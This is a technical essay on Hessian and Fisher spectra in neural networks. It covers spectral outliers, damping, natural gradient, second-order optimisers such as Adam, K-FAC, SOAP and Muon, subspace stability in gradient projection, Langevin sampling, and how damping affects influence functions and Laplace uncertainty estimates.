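This is the Baik–Ben Arous–Péché (BBP) transition. Below the threshold, the top estimated eigenvector is practically unrelated to the true one. With a million directions and 10,000 samples, the threshold is 11, so a true eigenvalue of 10 can't be distinguished from the bulk, whose estimated eigenvalues reach 121. A true eigenvalue of 20 separates from the bulk, but its estimate is about 125, and the squared overlap between its estimated and true eigenvectors is only 0.12. These figures are pessimistic for real networks, which have far fewer bulk eigenvalues of comparable size. Still, an outlier in an estimated spectrum may have the wrong size, and its eigenvector may point mostly in the wrong direction.

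Annesi, Bocchi and Cammarota (2025), in *Overparametrization bends the landscape*, look for this transition in the Hessian of an untrained network. A teacher network with p* hidden units produces the labels, and a student network with p hidden units starts from random weights. Both output the average of their hidden units' squared inputs. The dataset has αN examples, each with N random input values, and the loss is the squared error divided by the sum of the label and a constant a. When α is small, the Hessian's eigenvectors are unrelated to the teacher's weights. Above a critical α, an eigenvalue drops below the bulk, and its eigenvector is correlated with the teacher's weights.

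Wider students usually need less data for this. In the limit of many hidden units, the critical value is

α = p*(a + 1)/2.

For a teacher with one hidden unit and 1,000 inputs, that is 1,000 examples if a = 1, and 500 as a approaches zero. The lower figure matches the theoretical minimum that any method needs to learn anything about the teacher.

The correlation with the teacher can grow smoothly from zero at the transition in narrow students, but it jumps to a positive value in wide ones. The jump occurs when the density of bulk eigenvalues falls off extremely gradually at the edge. A finite matrix then has hardly any eigenvalues near the theoretical edge, so the outlier can emerge with less data than the formula predicts. Simulations with one hidden unit in each network confirmed this. In a few settings, extra student units slightly raised the predicted threshold, but Annesi and colleagues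 expect finite-size effects to cancel this increase in practice.

The result covers random weights and quadratic activations, and it does not show that gradient descent uses the outlier. It also depends on the labels. With ordinary squared error, the Fisher matrix of the same untrained student contains no information about the teacher.

### Counting parameters when there is no gap

A sloppy spectrum has no gap below its outliers where we could stop counting identifiable directions. If we call a direction identifiable when its standard error can be at most s, the Cramér–Rao bound requires its eigenvalue to be at least 1/(ns²). The table applies this rule to two spectra whose largest eigenvalue is 100. One is log-uniform with 100 eigenvalues per factor of ten, and the other has ten eigenvalues of 100 and all the rest at 10⁻⁸.

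| Examples | Standard error allowed | Log-uniform spectrum | Spectrum with a gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 400 | 10 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 600 | 10 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.1 | 600 | 10 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 800 | 10 |

When the spectrum has a wide gap, the number of identifiable parameters depends only on the model and its inputs over a large range of thresholds and sample sizes. If the spectrum is log-uniform, the number also depends on the threshold and sample size, so it means little unless both are reported with it.

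The choice of directions is uncertain too. With a cut-off at 400 directions, the last eigenvalue included is 0.01, and the next is only about 0.00023 smaller. An error of 0.0001, a millionth of the largest eigenvalue, raises the Davis–Kahan bound to about 60°.

### Do the subspaces stay put during training?

The Davis–Kahan theorem also applies to changes in the Hessian during training, where E is the difference between the Hessians at two steps. A subspace of eigenvectors should rotate slowly if a wide gap separates its eigenvalues from the rest, but it may rotate quickly if the cutoff falls inside the bulk of the spectrum.

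Gur-Ari and colleagues found this pattern in ten-class classifiers, using the Hessian on the full training set. They measured overlap by projecting later eigenvectors onto the subspace spanned by earlier ones and averaging the squared lengths of the projections. After about the first 100 steps, the overlap for the top ten eigenvectors stayed substantial over long stretches of training, while the overlap for the next ten decayed quickly. Individual eigenvectors within the top subspace sometimes rotated quickly. When they varied the size of the subspace, the overlap was level up to nine dimensions and fell from ten onwards, which fits the C − 1 outliers expected for a softmax classifier with C classes.

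Gradient subspaces differ from Hessian eigenspaces. GaLore, an optimiser that saves memory when training language models, takes the gradient for a weight matrix, which is itself a matrix, and projects it onto its top r left singular vectors. It then runs Adam on the smaller result and recomputes the vectors at regular intervals. These singular vectors come from first derivatives on a single batch and have one entry per row of the weight matrix, whereas a Hessian eigenvector comes from second derivatives and has one entry for every weight in the network.

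Researchers disagree about whether these gradient subspaces are stable. *SubTrack++* (2025) presents an optimiser that adjusts the previous subspace instead of computing a new one, which makes sense if the subspace drifts slowly. *Breaking the Frozen Subspace* (2025) measures the overlap between successive subspaces and proposes a way of choosing them that reduces it, on the grounds that the dominant subspace stops changing during pretraining and so confines the weight updates to similar directions.

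As a control, Thomas (2026), in *No Subspace to Track*, split a batch in half at a single training step of Pythia-160M and computed the top 128 singular vectors from each half. On a scale where 0 means identical subspaces and 1 means perpendicular ones, the two subspaces were 0.725 apart. Subspaces separated by a full refresh interval differed only slightly more, by 0.742. Two random 128-dimensional subspaces of a 768-dimensional space would be about 0.80 apart. Only about 39 of the 128 directions were reproducible.

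A few to about 20 directions account for half of the gradient's squared size, and after them the singular values decline smoothly. The 128th is only about 0.5% larger than the 129th, so a cut between them falls in the middle of a nearly flat tail. In ten pretrained language models, the two halves of a batch gave subspaces 0.67 to 0.83 apart. The number of reproducible directions fell from about 50 in the smallest Pythia model to 21 in one with 6.9 billion weights.

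This is strong evidence that most of the apparent rotation in those models is sampling noise, but two of the paper's conclusions aren't fully supported by the data. While Pythia-1B trained from scratch, its subspaces moved by 97% or more of the maximum at each refresh. The same-step control comes from other runs and gave lower values, so some of that movement may be real. Thomas also concludes that no amount of averaging would make the subspace well defined. But the gradient over the whole data distribution is a fixed matrix, and if its 128th and 129th singular values differ at all, enough averaging will make the subspace well defined. The experiments averaged up to 64 batches, so they suggest only that the amount needed is impractical.

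The reports of stability may be right about the strongest directions. A subspace can keep a stable core while sampling noise replaces its other directions, which is how Thomas explains some earlier findings of stability. GaLore doesn't need those other directions to be stable, because the top 128 directions kept about 67–73% of the squared gradient throughout training of the 1-billion-weight model. But replacing directions does harm Adam's running averages, which refer to the old ones. An optimiser that converted the averages to the new directions at each refresh lowered perplexity from 22.07 to 18.73, but it also corrected for projection errors, and the experiment did not separate the two effects.

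### The gap above zero

However wide the gap between outliers and bulk, only the gap above zero gives gradient descent an exponential rate for the whole error. The same number limits Langevin sampling, the continuous-time process behind SGLD. For a quadratic loss ½wᵀSw, the process is

dw = −Sw dt + √2 dB,

where dB is random noise, and the weights end up normally distributed with covariance S⁻¹. Along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ, the mean decays as e^(−λt). If the process starts from a single point, the variance at time t is

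(1 − e^(−2λt))/λ.

Lelièvre, Nier and Pavliotis (2012), in *Optimal non-reversible linear drift for the convergence to equilibrium of a diffusion*, show that the whole distribution approaches its limit at a rate equal to the smallest eigenvalue of S. They also call this rate a spectral gap, but the gap is in the spectrum of the Fokker–Planck operator, which describes how the probability density changes over time. On a quadratic loss, the operator's eigenvalues are minus the sums of whole-number multiples of the eigenvalues of S, so the non-zero one closest to zero is minus the smallest eigenvalue of S.

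With S equal to the Hessian of the two-weight regression, the influence of the starting point fades in about 0.01 units of time for w1 and about 100 for w2. The variance of w2 should reach 100, but after one unit of time it is only 2. A short run from trained weights therefore understates uncertainty most in the directions where it is greatest. *Applied bifidelity material response model construction and uncertainty quantification* (2026) starts an ensemble of networks near a trained fit and samples with a process of this kind, using a learned matrix in place of S. The user has to choose the run length, which affects how far the ensemble spreads along weak directions.

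Lelièvre and colleagues also found a way to stop the smallest eigenvalue from limiting the convergence rate. They add a rotating force, −JSw with J antisymmetric, which leaves the final distribution unchanged. The best choice of J raises the rate to the *average* eigenvalue, from 0.01 to 50 in the two-weight case. The error bound gains a factor that grows as the condition number to the power 3.5, but at the new rate the process would offset this in about 0.6 units of time, ignoring a further constant. However, the method requires knowing S, and Lelièvre and colleagues point out that efficient ways to draw from a normal distribution already exist.

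The link between the smallest eigenvalue and the sampling rate holds only for quadratic losses. If λ = 0 and the loss is exactly flat, the variance grows as 2t. On the loss cθ⁴, the Hessian at the minimum is also zero, but the distribution still settles exponentially, at a rate proportional to √c, because the loss rises steeply away from the minimum.

That steep rise creates a different problem for samplers that take finite steps. On the loss θ⁴ with a step size of 0.01, gradient steps overshoot the minimum by more each time once θ exceeds about 7, and noise will sooner or later carry the sampler there. In *From Global to Local*, Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025) show that standard convergence guarantees for SGLD do not cover such losses, including those of linear networks with two or more layers. They therefore compared five samplers on linear networks like those Lau and colleagues had used.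 The most accurate was a version of SGLD that rescales the step for each weight.

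## Rescaling and damping the weak directions

Gradient descent is slow along weak directions because it uses the same step size in every direction. Dividing the gradient's component along each eigenvector by the corresponding eigenvalue would fix this, but small eigenvalues are hard to measure, and an error in one can make the step far too long. Practical methods therefore limit how much they enlarge steps along weak directions.

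### The natural gradient step

Gradient descent moves in the direction that lowers the loss fastest per unit of distance in weight space. The natural gradient, which Shun-ichi Amari introduced in 1998, instead measures distance by how far the output distribution moves. A small change d changes the loss by about ∇Lᵀd and moves the outputs by a KL divergence of about ½dᵀFd. Minimising

∇Lᵀd + (1/2η)·dᵀFd

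over d gives

d = −ηF⁻¹∇L.

On a quadratic loss whose Hessian equals F, the slope along an eigenvector is λ times the error, so dividing by λ gives the error. Each step then multiplies the error by 1 − η in every direction. In the two-weight regression, a single step with η = 1 moves both weights to the values that minimise the loss.

Dividing by the Hessian instead gives Newton's method, which steps uphill along directions of negative curvature. In the network z = b·max(a·x, 0) with x = y = 1, start at a = b = ½, where the loss is 0.28. The Hessian's eigenvalue along the gradient is −¼, so the Newton step goes to a = b = −1, where the unit outputs zero, the loss is 0.5 and the gradient is zero. The Gauss–Newton eigenvalue in the same direction is ½, so the Gauss–Newton step goes to a = b = 1.25, where the loss is 0.16. *Error whitening* (2026) notes that researchers have repeatedly seen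 Gauss–Newton steps outperform Newton steps.

### Damping

F has no inverse if any eigenvalue is zero. When F and the gradient come from the same examples, the gradient has no component along a null direction, so one can use the Moore–Penrose inverse, which inverts the non-zero eigenvalues and leaves the others at zero. In practice the examples often differ. A Fisher matrix estimated from 50 images in ten classes has at most 450 non-zero eigenvalues, and the gradient from another batch has components along its null directions.

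Damping adds a constant γ to every eigenvalue before inverting:

d = −η(F + γI)⁻¹∇L.

Damping is equivalent to penalising the length of the step. Unlike weight decay, it does not move the minimum. With damping, each step removes a fraction ηλ/(λ + γ) of the error along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ. The table gives these fractions for the two-weight regression with η = 1.

| Damping γ | Fraction for w1 | Fraction for w2 | Ratio |
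|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 0.9999 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.0099 | 100 |
| 100 | 0.5 | 0.0001 | 5,000 |
| Plain gradient descent, η = 0.01 | 1 | 0.0001 | 10,000 |

With a damping of 1, the error in w2 takes about 100 steps to shrink by a factor of e, compared with about 10,000 for gradient descent.

### How rescaling amplifies noise

Near the true weights, the gradient from a batch of B examples has a noise variance of λ/B along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ. The noise's standard deviation is therefore proportional to √λ, and because the natural gradient divides by λ, its steps are noisiest in the weakest directions. With B = 100, the standard deviation of the gradient noise in the two-weight regression is 1 along w1 and 0.01 along w2. Dividing by the eigenvalues changes these to 0.01 and 1. The resulting noise in w2 equals the Cramér–Rao limit for 100 examples, because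 a full natural gradient step roughly solves the regression for that batch alone.

When noise and progress balance, the error along an eigenvector has a variance of about η/(2B(λ + γ)) for small η. Multiplying by ½λ and adding up the directions gives an excess loss of

(η/4B) × Σ λ/(λ + γ).

The sum is the effective dimension, with the damping in place of the prior. Without damping, every non-zero direction adds as much to the sum as the strongest one. With 450,000 such directions, η = 0.1 and B = 1,000, the formula gives 11, far more than the loss from random guessing among ten classes.

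Rescaling therefore helps most when batches are large or when the weights are still far from the minimum. *New insights and perspectives on the natural gradient method* shows that ordinary SGD with a constant step size eventually converges as fast as the natural gradient if one averages the weights over the steps. The natural gradient can still make much more progress in a limited number of steps.

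### Why small eigenvalues are the least reliable

These calculations take F as known. If the estimate has an error matrix E with ‖E‖ = 1, an eigenvalue of 100 is estimated as between 99 and 101, and its inverse is accurate to about 1%. An eigenvalue of 0.01 can be estimated as anything from 0 to 1.01, so its inverse, which should be 100, can be anything from 0.99 to infinity. With a damping of 1, the inverse stays between 0.5 and 1 for any of these estimates, so damping about as large as the error limits how much the error can change the inverse.

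Sampling also makes some estimated eigenvalues too small and others too large. Suppose 1,000 directions all have eigenvalue 1, and we estimate F from 2,000 gradients with roughly normal noise. The estimated eigenvalues then range from about 0.09 to 2.9. Dividing by them makes steps up to 12 times too long in some directions and up to 3 times too short in others. With 1,000 gradients, the lower end of the range reaches zero.

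Features that appear in few inputs are another source of error. *Tradeoffs of Diagonal Fisher Information Matrix Estimators* (Soen and Sun, 2024) shows that the variance from sampling N labels for a fixed input falls as 1/N. For squared error with one output, the relative error is √(2/N) for both strong and weak weights. But when inputs are sampled, Sun gives a single-neuron example in which the relative error can be arbitrarily large, because rare, extreme inputs contribute much of the Fisher information.

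In the earlier example where x2 is 10 for one input in 10,000 and zero otherwise, a sample of 1,000 inputs has a 90% chance of missing the feature. If it does, the estimated eigenvalue is 0 instead of 0.01. If w2 is off by 1 and the next batch of 1,000 contains one such input, the slope along w2 is 0.1. The step is then 10 million long with a damping of 10⁻⁸ and 0.1 long with a damping of 1.

Granziol and Baskerville (2020), in *A Random Matrix Theory Approach to Damping in Deep Learning*, split damping into two effects. Since

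F + γI = (1 + γ)·[F/(1 + γ) + γI/(1 + γ)],

damping lowers the step size and also shrinks the estimated matrix towards the identity, a common statistical remedy for noisy covariance estimates. With γ = 1, the step size halves and the eigenvalues 100 and 0.01 become 50.5 and 0.505. Granziol and Baskerville conjecture that methods such as Adam can generalise worse than SGD because they move too far along flat directions, where the estimates are noisiest. More shrinkage closed the gap in logistic regression and several deep networks. This supports the conjecture, but stronger damping also changes how far training moves along each direction, so it does not isolate estimation noise as the cause.

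### Steps from the empirical Fisher

Replacing F with the empirical Fisher can give steps of the wrong length even with unlimited data. In the two-weight regression with Gaussian inputs, let e be the error in the weights. With η = 1, the natural gradient step removes e completely, while the empirical Fisher removes only

e / (1 + 3eᵀFe).

If w1 is off by 1, the step is 301 times too short. If w1 is off by 10, the step is 30,001 times too short, so a tenfold larger error gives a step about a tenth as long. Kunstner and colleagues described this problem in 2019, noting that far from a good fit, the step length is almost inversely proportional to the size of the gradient. Without label noise, the 1 in the denominator disappears, and the steps grow without limit as the fit improves.

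The direction is right in this example only because the inputs are Gaussian. In one of Kunstner and colleagues' regression experiments, the empirical Fisher step pointed almost opposite to the natural gradient. In a classification experiment, its direction was right but the step lengths were poor. On another dataset, the empirical Fisher step worked well.

To explain such successes, they suggested that the empirical Fisher adapts steps to gradient noise instead of curvature. The empirical Fisher equals the covariance of the per-example gradients plus the outer product of the average gradient with itself, so dividing by it can shorten steps in noisy directions. Dangel and colleagues suggest the same explanation for Adam.

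Adam divides by the square root of its running average of squared gradients, which avoids the inverse scaling. *Adam or Gauss-Newton?* (Liu, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) proves that in linear regression with single-example gradients, Adam's scaling matches the diagonal of the Gauss–Newton matrix to the power −½, up to a factor that depends on the loss. The empirical Fisher can therefore contain curvature information in that setting, even though it estimates the Fisher matrix poorly.

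With full-batch gradients, Adam divides each gradient entry by its own size, which can work better than dividing by diagonal curvature. Liu and colleagues give an example with two groups of d weights. Every entry of the Hessian is 1 in the first group, which makes the largest eigenvalue d, and the Hessian is the identity matrix in the second. All the diagonal entries are 1, so diagonal Gauss–Newton scaling changes nothing, and the step size must stay below 2/d for both groups. Adam's effective step size settles near 2/d in the first group and near 2 in the second.

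### What common optimisers do to weak directions

Adam keeps a running average v of each weight's squared gradient and divides the averaged gradient by √v + ε, where the constant ε acts as damping. Near the true weights, v is roughly proportional to the diagonal of the Fisher matrix, so progress along an axis with curvature λ is proportional to λ/√λ, or √λ. Adam cannot correct for the matrix's off-diagonal entries. In the regression with tilted eigenvectors, both diagonal entries are 50, so Adam scales both weights equally.

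For a layer whose weight matrix has gradient G, K-FAC's step is proportional to S⁻¹GA⁻¹, where A and S are the layer's activation and gradient correlation matrices. If the layer has 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, A and S have 2 million entries in total, compared with a trillion in the layer's full Fisher block.

A common shortcut adds √γ to each factor's eigenvalues instead of adding γ to their products, which can damp weak directions much more than intended. Suppose the factors have eigenvalues 100 and 0.0001, so their product is 0.01. With γ = 0.0001, adding γ to the product gives 0.0101, but the shortcut gives (100 + 0.01) × (0.0001 + 0.01) ≈ 1.01.

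For a weight matrix with gradient G, Shampoo averages GGᵀ and GᵀG over training steps to get matrices L and R, and uses L^(−1/4)·G·R^(−1/4) as its update. SOAP runs Adam in the coordinates given by the eigenvectors of L and R. Muon stores only the averaged gradient of each weight matrix, writes it as UΣVᵀ, and uses UVᵀ as the update, which sets every non-zero singular value to 1. Khona, Vavre and colleagues (2026) point out in *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* that Shampoo gives the same update if L and R contain only the current gradient. *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025) notes that Muon uses AdamW for embeddings, normalisation parameters and the output layer.

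Muon approximates UVᵀ with a few matrix multiplications. The simplest version replaces each singular value s with 1.5s − 0.5s³ in every round, so small values grow by half each time. After five rounds, a value of 0.001 has reached only 0.0076, so stopping early damps the weakest singular directions. Khona and colleagues use 16 rounds with better coefficients.

The next table shows how many times faster each method learns the strong direction than the weak one in the two-weight regression. The ratios are calculated for small batches near the minimum, without momentum or damping.

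| Method | Eigenvectors along the weights | Tilted eigenvectors |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Adam | 100 | 10,000 |
| Shampoo | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| SOAP | 100 | 100 |
| K-FAC | 1 | 1 |
| Muon | 10,000 | 10,000 |

K-FAC is exact here because the model has one layer and one output. Muon does not help because the update to a one-row weight matrix has only one singular value, so orthogonalising the update changes only its length. In a large matrix, Muon can equalise hundreds of singular values, but the corresponding singular directions are not eigenvectors of the Hessian.

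### Comparisons in language-model training

Abreu, Kakade and colleagues (2025), in *The Potential of Second-Order Optimization for LLMs*, measured how much these approximations lose. They trained language models with 150 million weights using the full Gauss–Newton matrix, without storing it. At each step, they replaced the network with its linear approximation and the loss with a quadratic one, and minimised the result with many small Muon steps. With very large batches, this method reached a loss of 3.25 in 54 steps. A version that treated each layer separately took 78 steps, SOAP took 292, and Muon took about 16 times as many as full Gauss–Newton.

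The comparison counts outer steps, not computing time. Each outer step used 240 million tokens, split into about 1,800 inner steps of about 131,000 tokens each, and training ran roughly 1.5 times slower than usual. At batch sizes up to 4 million tokens, Gauss–Newton was no better than SOAP, as expected if gradient noise limits the benefit of rescaling. Abreu and colleagues suspect that the inner steps did not find the exact Gauss–Newton update. Incomplete minimisation leaves weak directions partly uncorrected, much as damping does.

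Khona and colleagues compared practical optimisers on larger models. On a model with 72 billion weights, 8 billion of them active for each token, Muon reached a lower training loss than AdamW with twice the batch size. Muon's average coding score was higher than AdamW's (63.5 vs 59.0), but its average maths score was lower (80.8 vs 84.0). In a separate comparison on a 30-billion-weight model, a modified SOAP had a slightly lower loss than Muon.

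They also found that outdated curvature can destabilise training. The standard SOAP code updates its eigenvectors only about every ten steps and leaves out the current gradient. With large batches, this caused loss spikes in a 621-million-weight model and made an 8-billion-weight model diverge. Updating the eigenvectors at every step, using the current gradient as well, fixed the problem.

Kim, Shin and colleagues (2026) report in *AMUSE* that Muon is now used to train large models, including Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4. They measured its updates in small networks and found that orthogonalisation reduces the share of each update that lies along the top Hessian eigenvectors. But it also enlarges any small movement that remains along them, so the weights keep oscillating in those directions.

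The AMUSE optimiser keeps both the fast-moving weights z that Muon updates and a running average x, in which the bouncing largely cancels. It computes gradients at (1 − β)z + βx, with β rising towards 1 during training. On a 720-million-weight model, AMUSE matched Muon's final result in about two thirds of the steps. AMUSE averaged 46.3% accuracy on seven tasks, compared with 45.3% for Muon and 44.7% for AdamW. It stores one more copy of the weights than Muon. The largest model tested had 1.3 billion weights.

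### Do layers need to share curvature?

K-FAC, Shampoo and SOAP leave out curvature that links layers. Granziol and Juarev tested the assumption that layers are unlinked on Qwen-0.6B, a 28-layer language model. They multiplied the Hessian by a random vector v and took one layer's part of the result. They then set v to zero outside that layer and repeated the multiplication. If the Hessian had no links between layers, the two results would be identical. Instead, the relative error between them was 0.94 and their cosine similarity was 0.31.

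For a random v, the squared cosine roughly estimates the share of the squared result that comes from within the layer. Here that share is about 10%, whereas it would be about 1/28, or 3.6%, if all entries of the Hessian were equally large. Entries that link layers are therefore smaller on average than those within a layer, but they still contribute about 90% of the squared result because there are 27 times as many of them.

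A fine-tuned coding model with 1.3 billion weights gave a relative error of 1.21 and a cosine of 0.004. I trust this result less because the squares of the two numbers should add up to about 1 for random vectors, as they do for Qwen (0.98), but here they add up to 1.47. Numerical error may explain this, since the average difference was only 0.0044 and Granziol and Juarev put typical errors in bfloat16 at about 0.01.

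The Qwen result is harder to dismiss, but Abreu and colleagues' layer-by-layer method needed only 1.4 times as many steps as the full one. This may be partly because Granziol and Juarev tested the Hessian, whereas these optimisers approximate the Fisher or Gauss–Newton matrix. In a ReLU network, the output is piecewise linear in any one layer's weights, so the residual term that separates the Hessian from the Gauss–Newton matrix links only weights in different layers.

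An optimiser also needs a good step along the gradient, not accurate products with random vectors. In the two-layer network at a = b = 0.9, the output is 0.81 and the target is 1. The layer-by-layer method sizes each layer's step to remove the whole error, so the two steps together overshoot to 1.23. Halving both steps gives exactly the full Gauss–Newton step, which reaches 1.01. Abreu and colleagues chose the length of each step by trying several values, and the layer-by-layer version needed smaller steps to stay stable. A matrix that ignores links between layers can therefore approximate the full matrix poorly but still give a useful direction.

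### Influence functions and Laplace approximations

Influence functions estimate how a model would change if one training example had more or less weight. Giving example i extra weight ε moves the minimum by about −εH⁻¹∇ℓᵢ, where ℓᵢ is the loss on that example. The effect on some output f is therefore proportional to

∇fᵀH⁻¹∇ℓᵢ.

*Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (2026) describes the damped Gauss–Newton matrix as the usual remedy for a singular Hessian. Each eigenvector then contributes the product of the two gradients' components along it, divided by the sum of its eigenvalue λ and the damping term γ.

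The choice of γ can change which training examples appear to matter. In the two-weight regression, for example, we can compare how training examples with inputs (5, 0) and (0, 0.05), each with a residual of 1, affect the prediction at (1, 0.1).

| Damping | First example | Second example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.050 | 0.50 |
| 0.01 | 0.050 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.050 | 0.0050 |

Without damping, the second example has ten times as much influence as the first, but with a damping of 1 it has only a tenth as much. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) therefore computes influence in a toy model at several damping values.

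Damping also changes what the score means. *Steering by Influence* (2026) explains that the damped Gauss–Newton version describes a model that gives the example more weight while staying close to its current parameters. A larger γ keeps the model closer to them, so scores computed with different values of γ measure different things.

Using the Hessian itself requires even more damping. *Scalable Data Attribution via Forward-Only Test-Time Inference* (2025) computes the damped inverse as the limit of a sum over repeated gradient steps, and this sum converges only if every damped eigenvalue is positive. The 70-billion-weight model's most negative measured eigenvalue on Wikipedia text was −82,222, so γ would have to exceed 82,222. Nearly all directions would then have almost the same damped eigenvalue, so the score would contain little information about their curvature.

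A Laplace approximation uses the same inverse to estimate uncertainty. It treats the weights as normally distributed around their trained values, with variance 1/(n(λ + γ)), the same as under weight decay of strength γ. With 10,000 examples, the predicted standard error at the input (0, 1) is 0.1 without damping and 0.01 with a damping of 1.

Averaged over the training inputs, the variance of a Laplace approximation's predictions is proportional to the effective dimension. In Ji and colleagues' measurements on Pythia-1B, the effective dimension of the model's components grew roughly as α^(−0.6). With the damping γ in place of α, these measurements suggest that lowering γ from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁶ would raise the reported variance from those components about sixteenfold, with the same weights and data.
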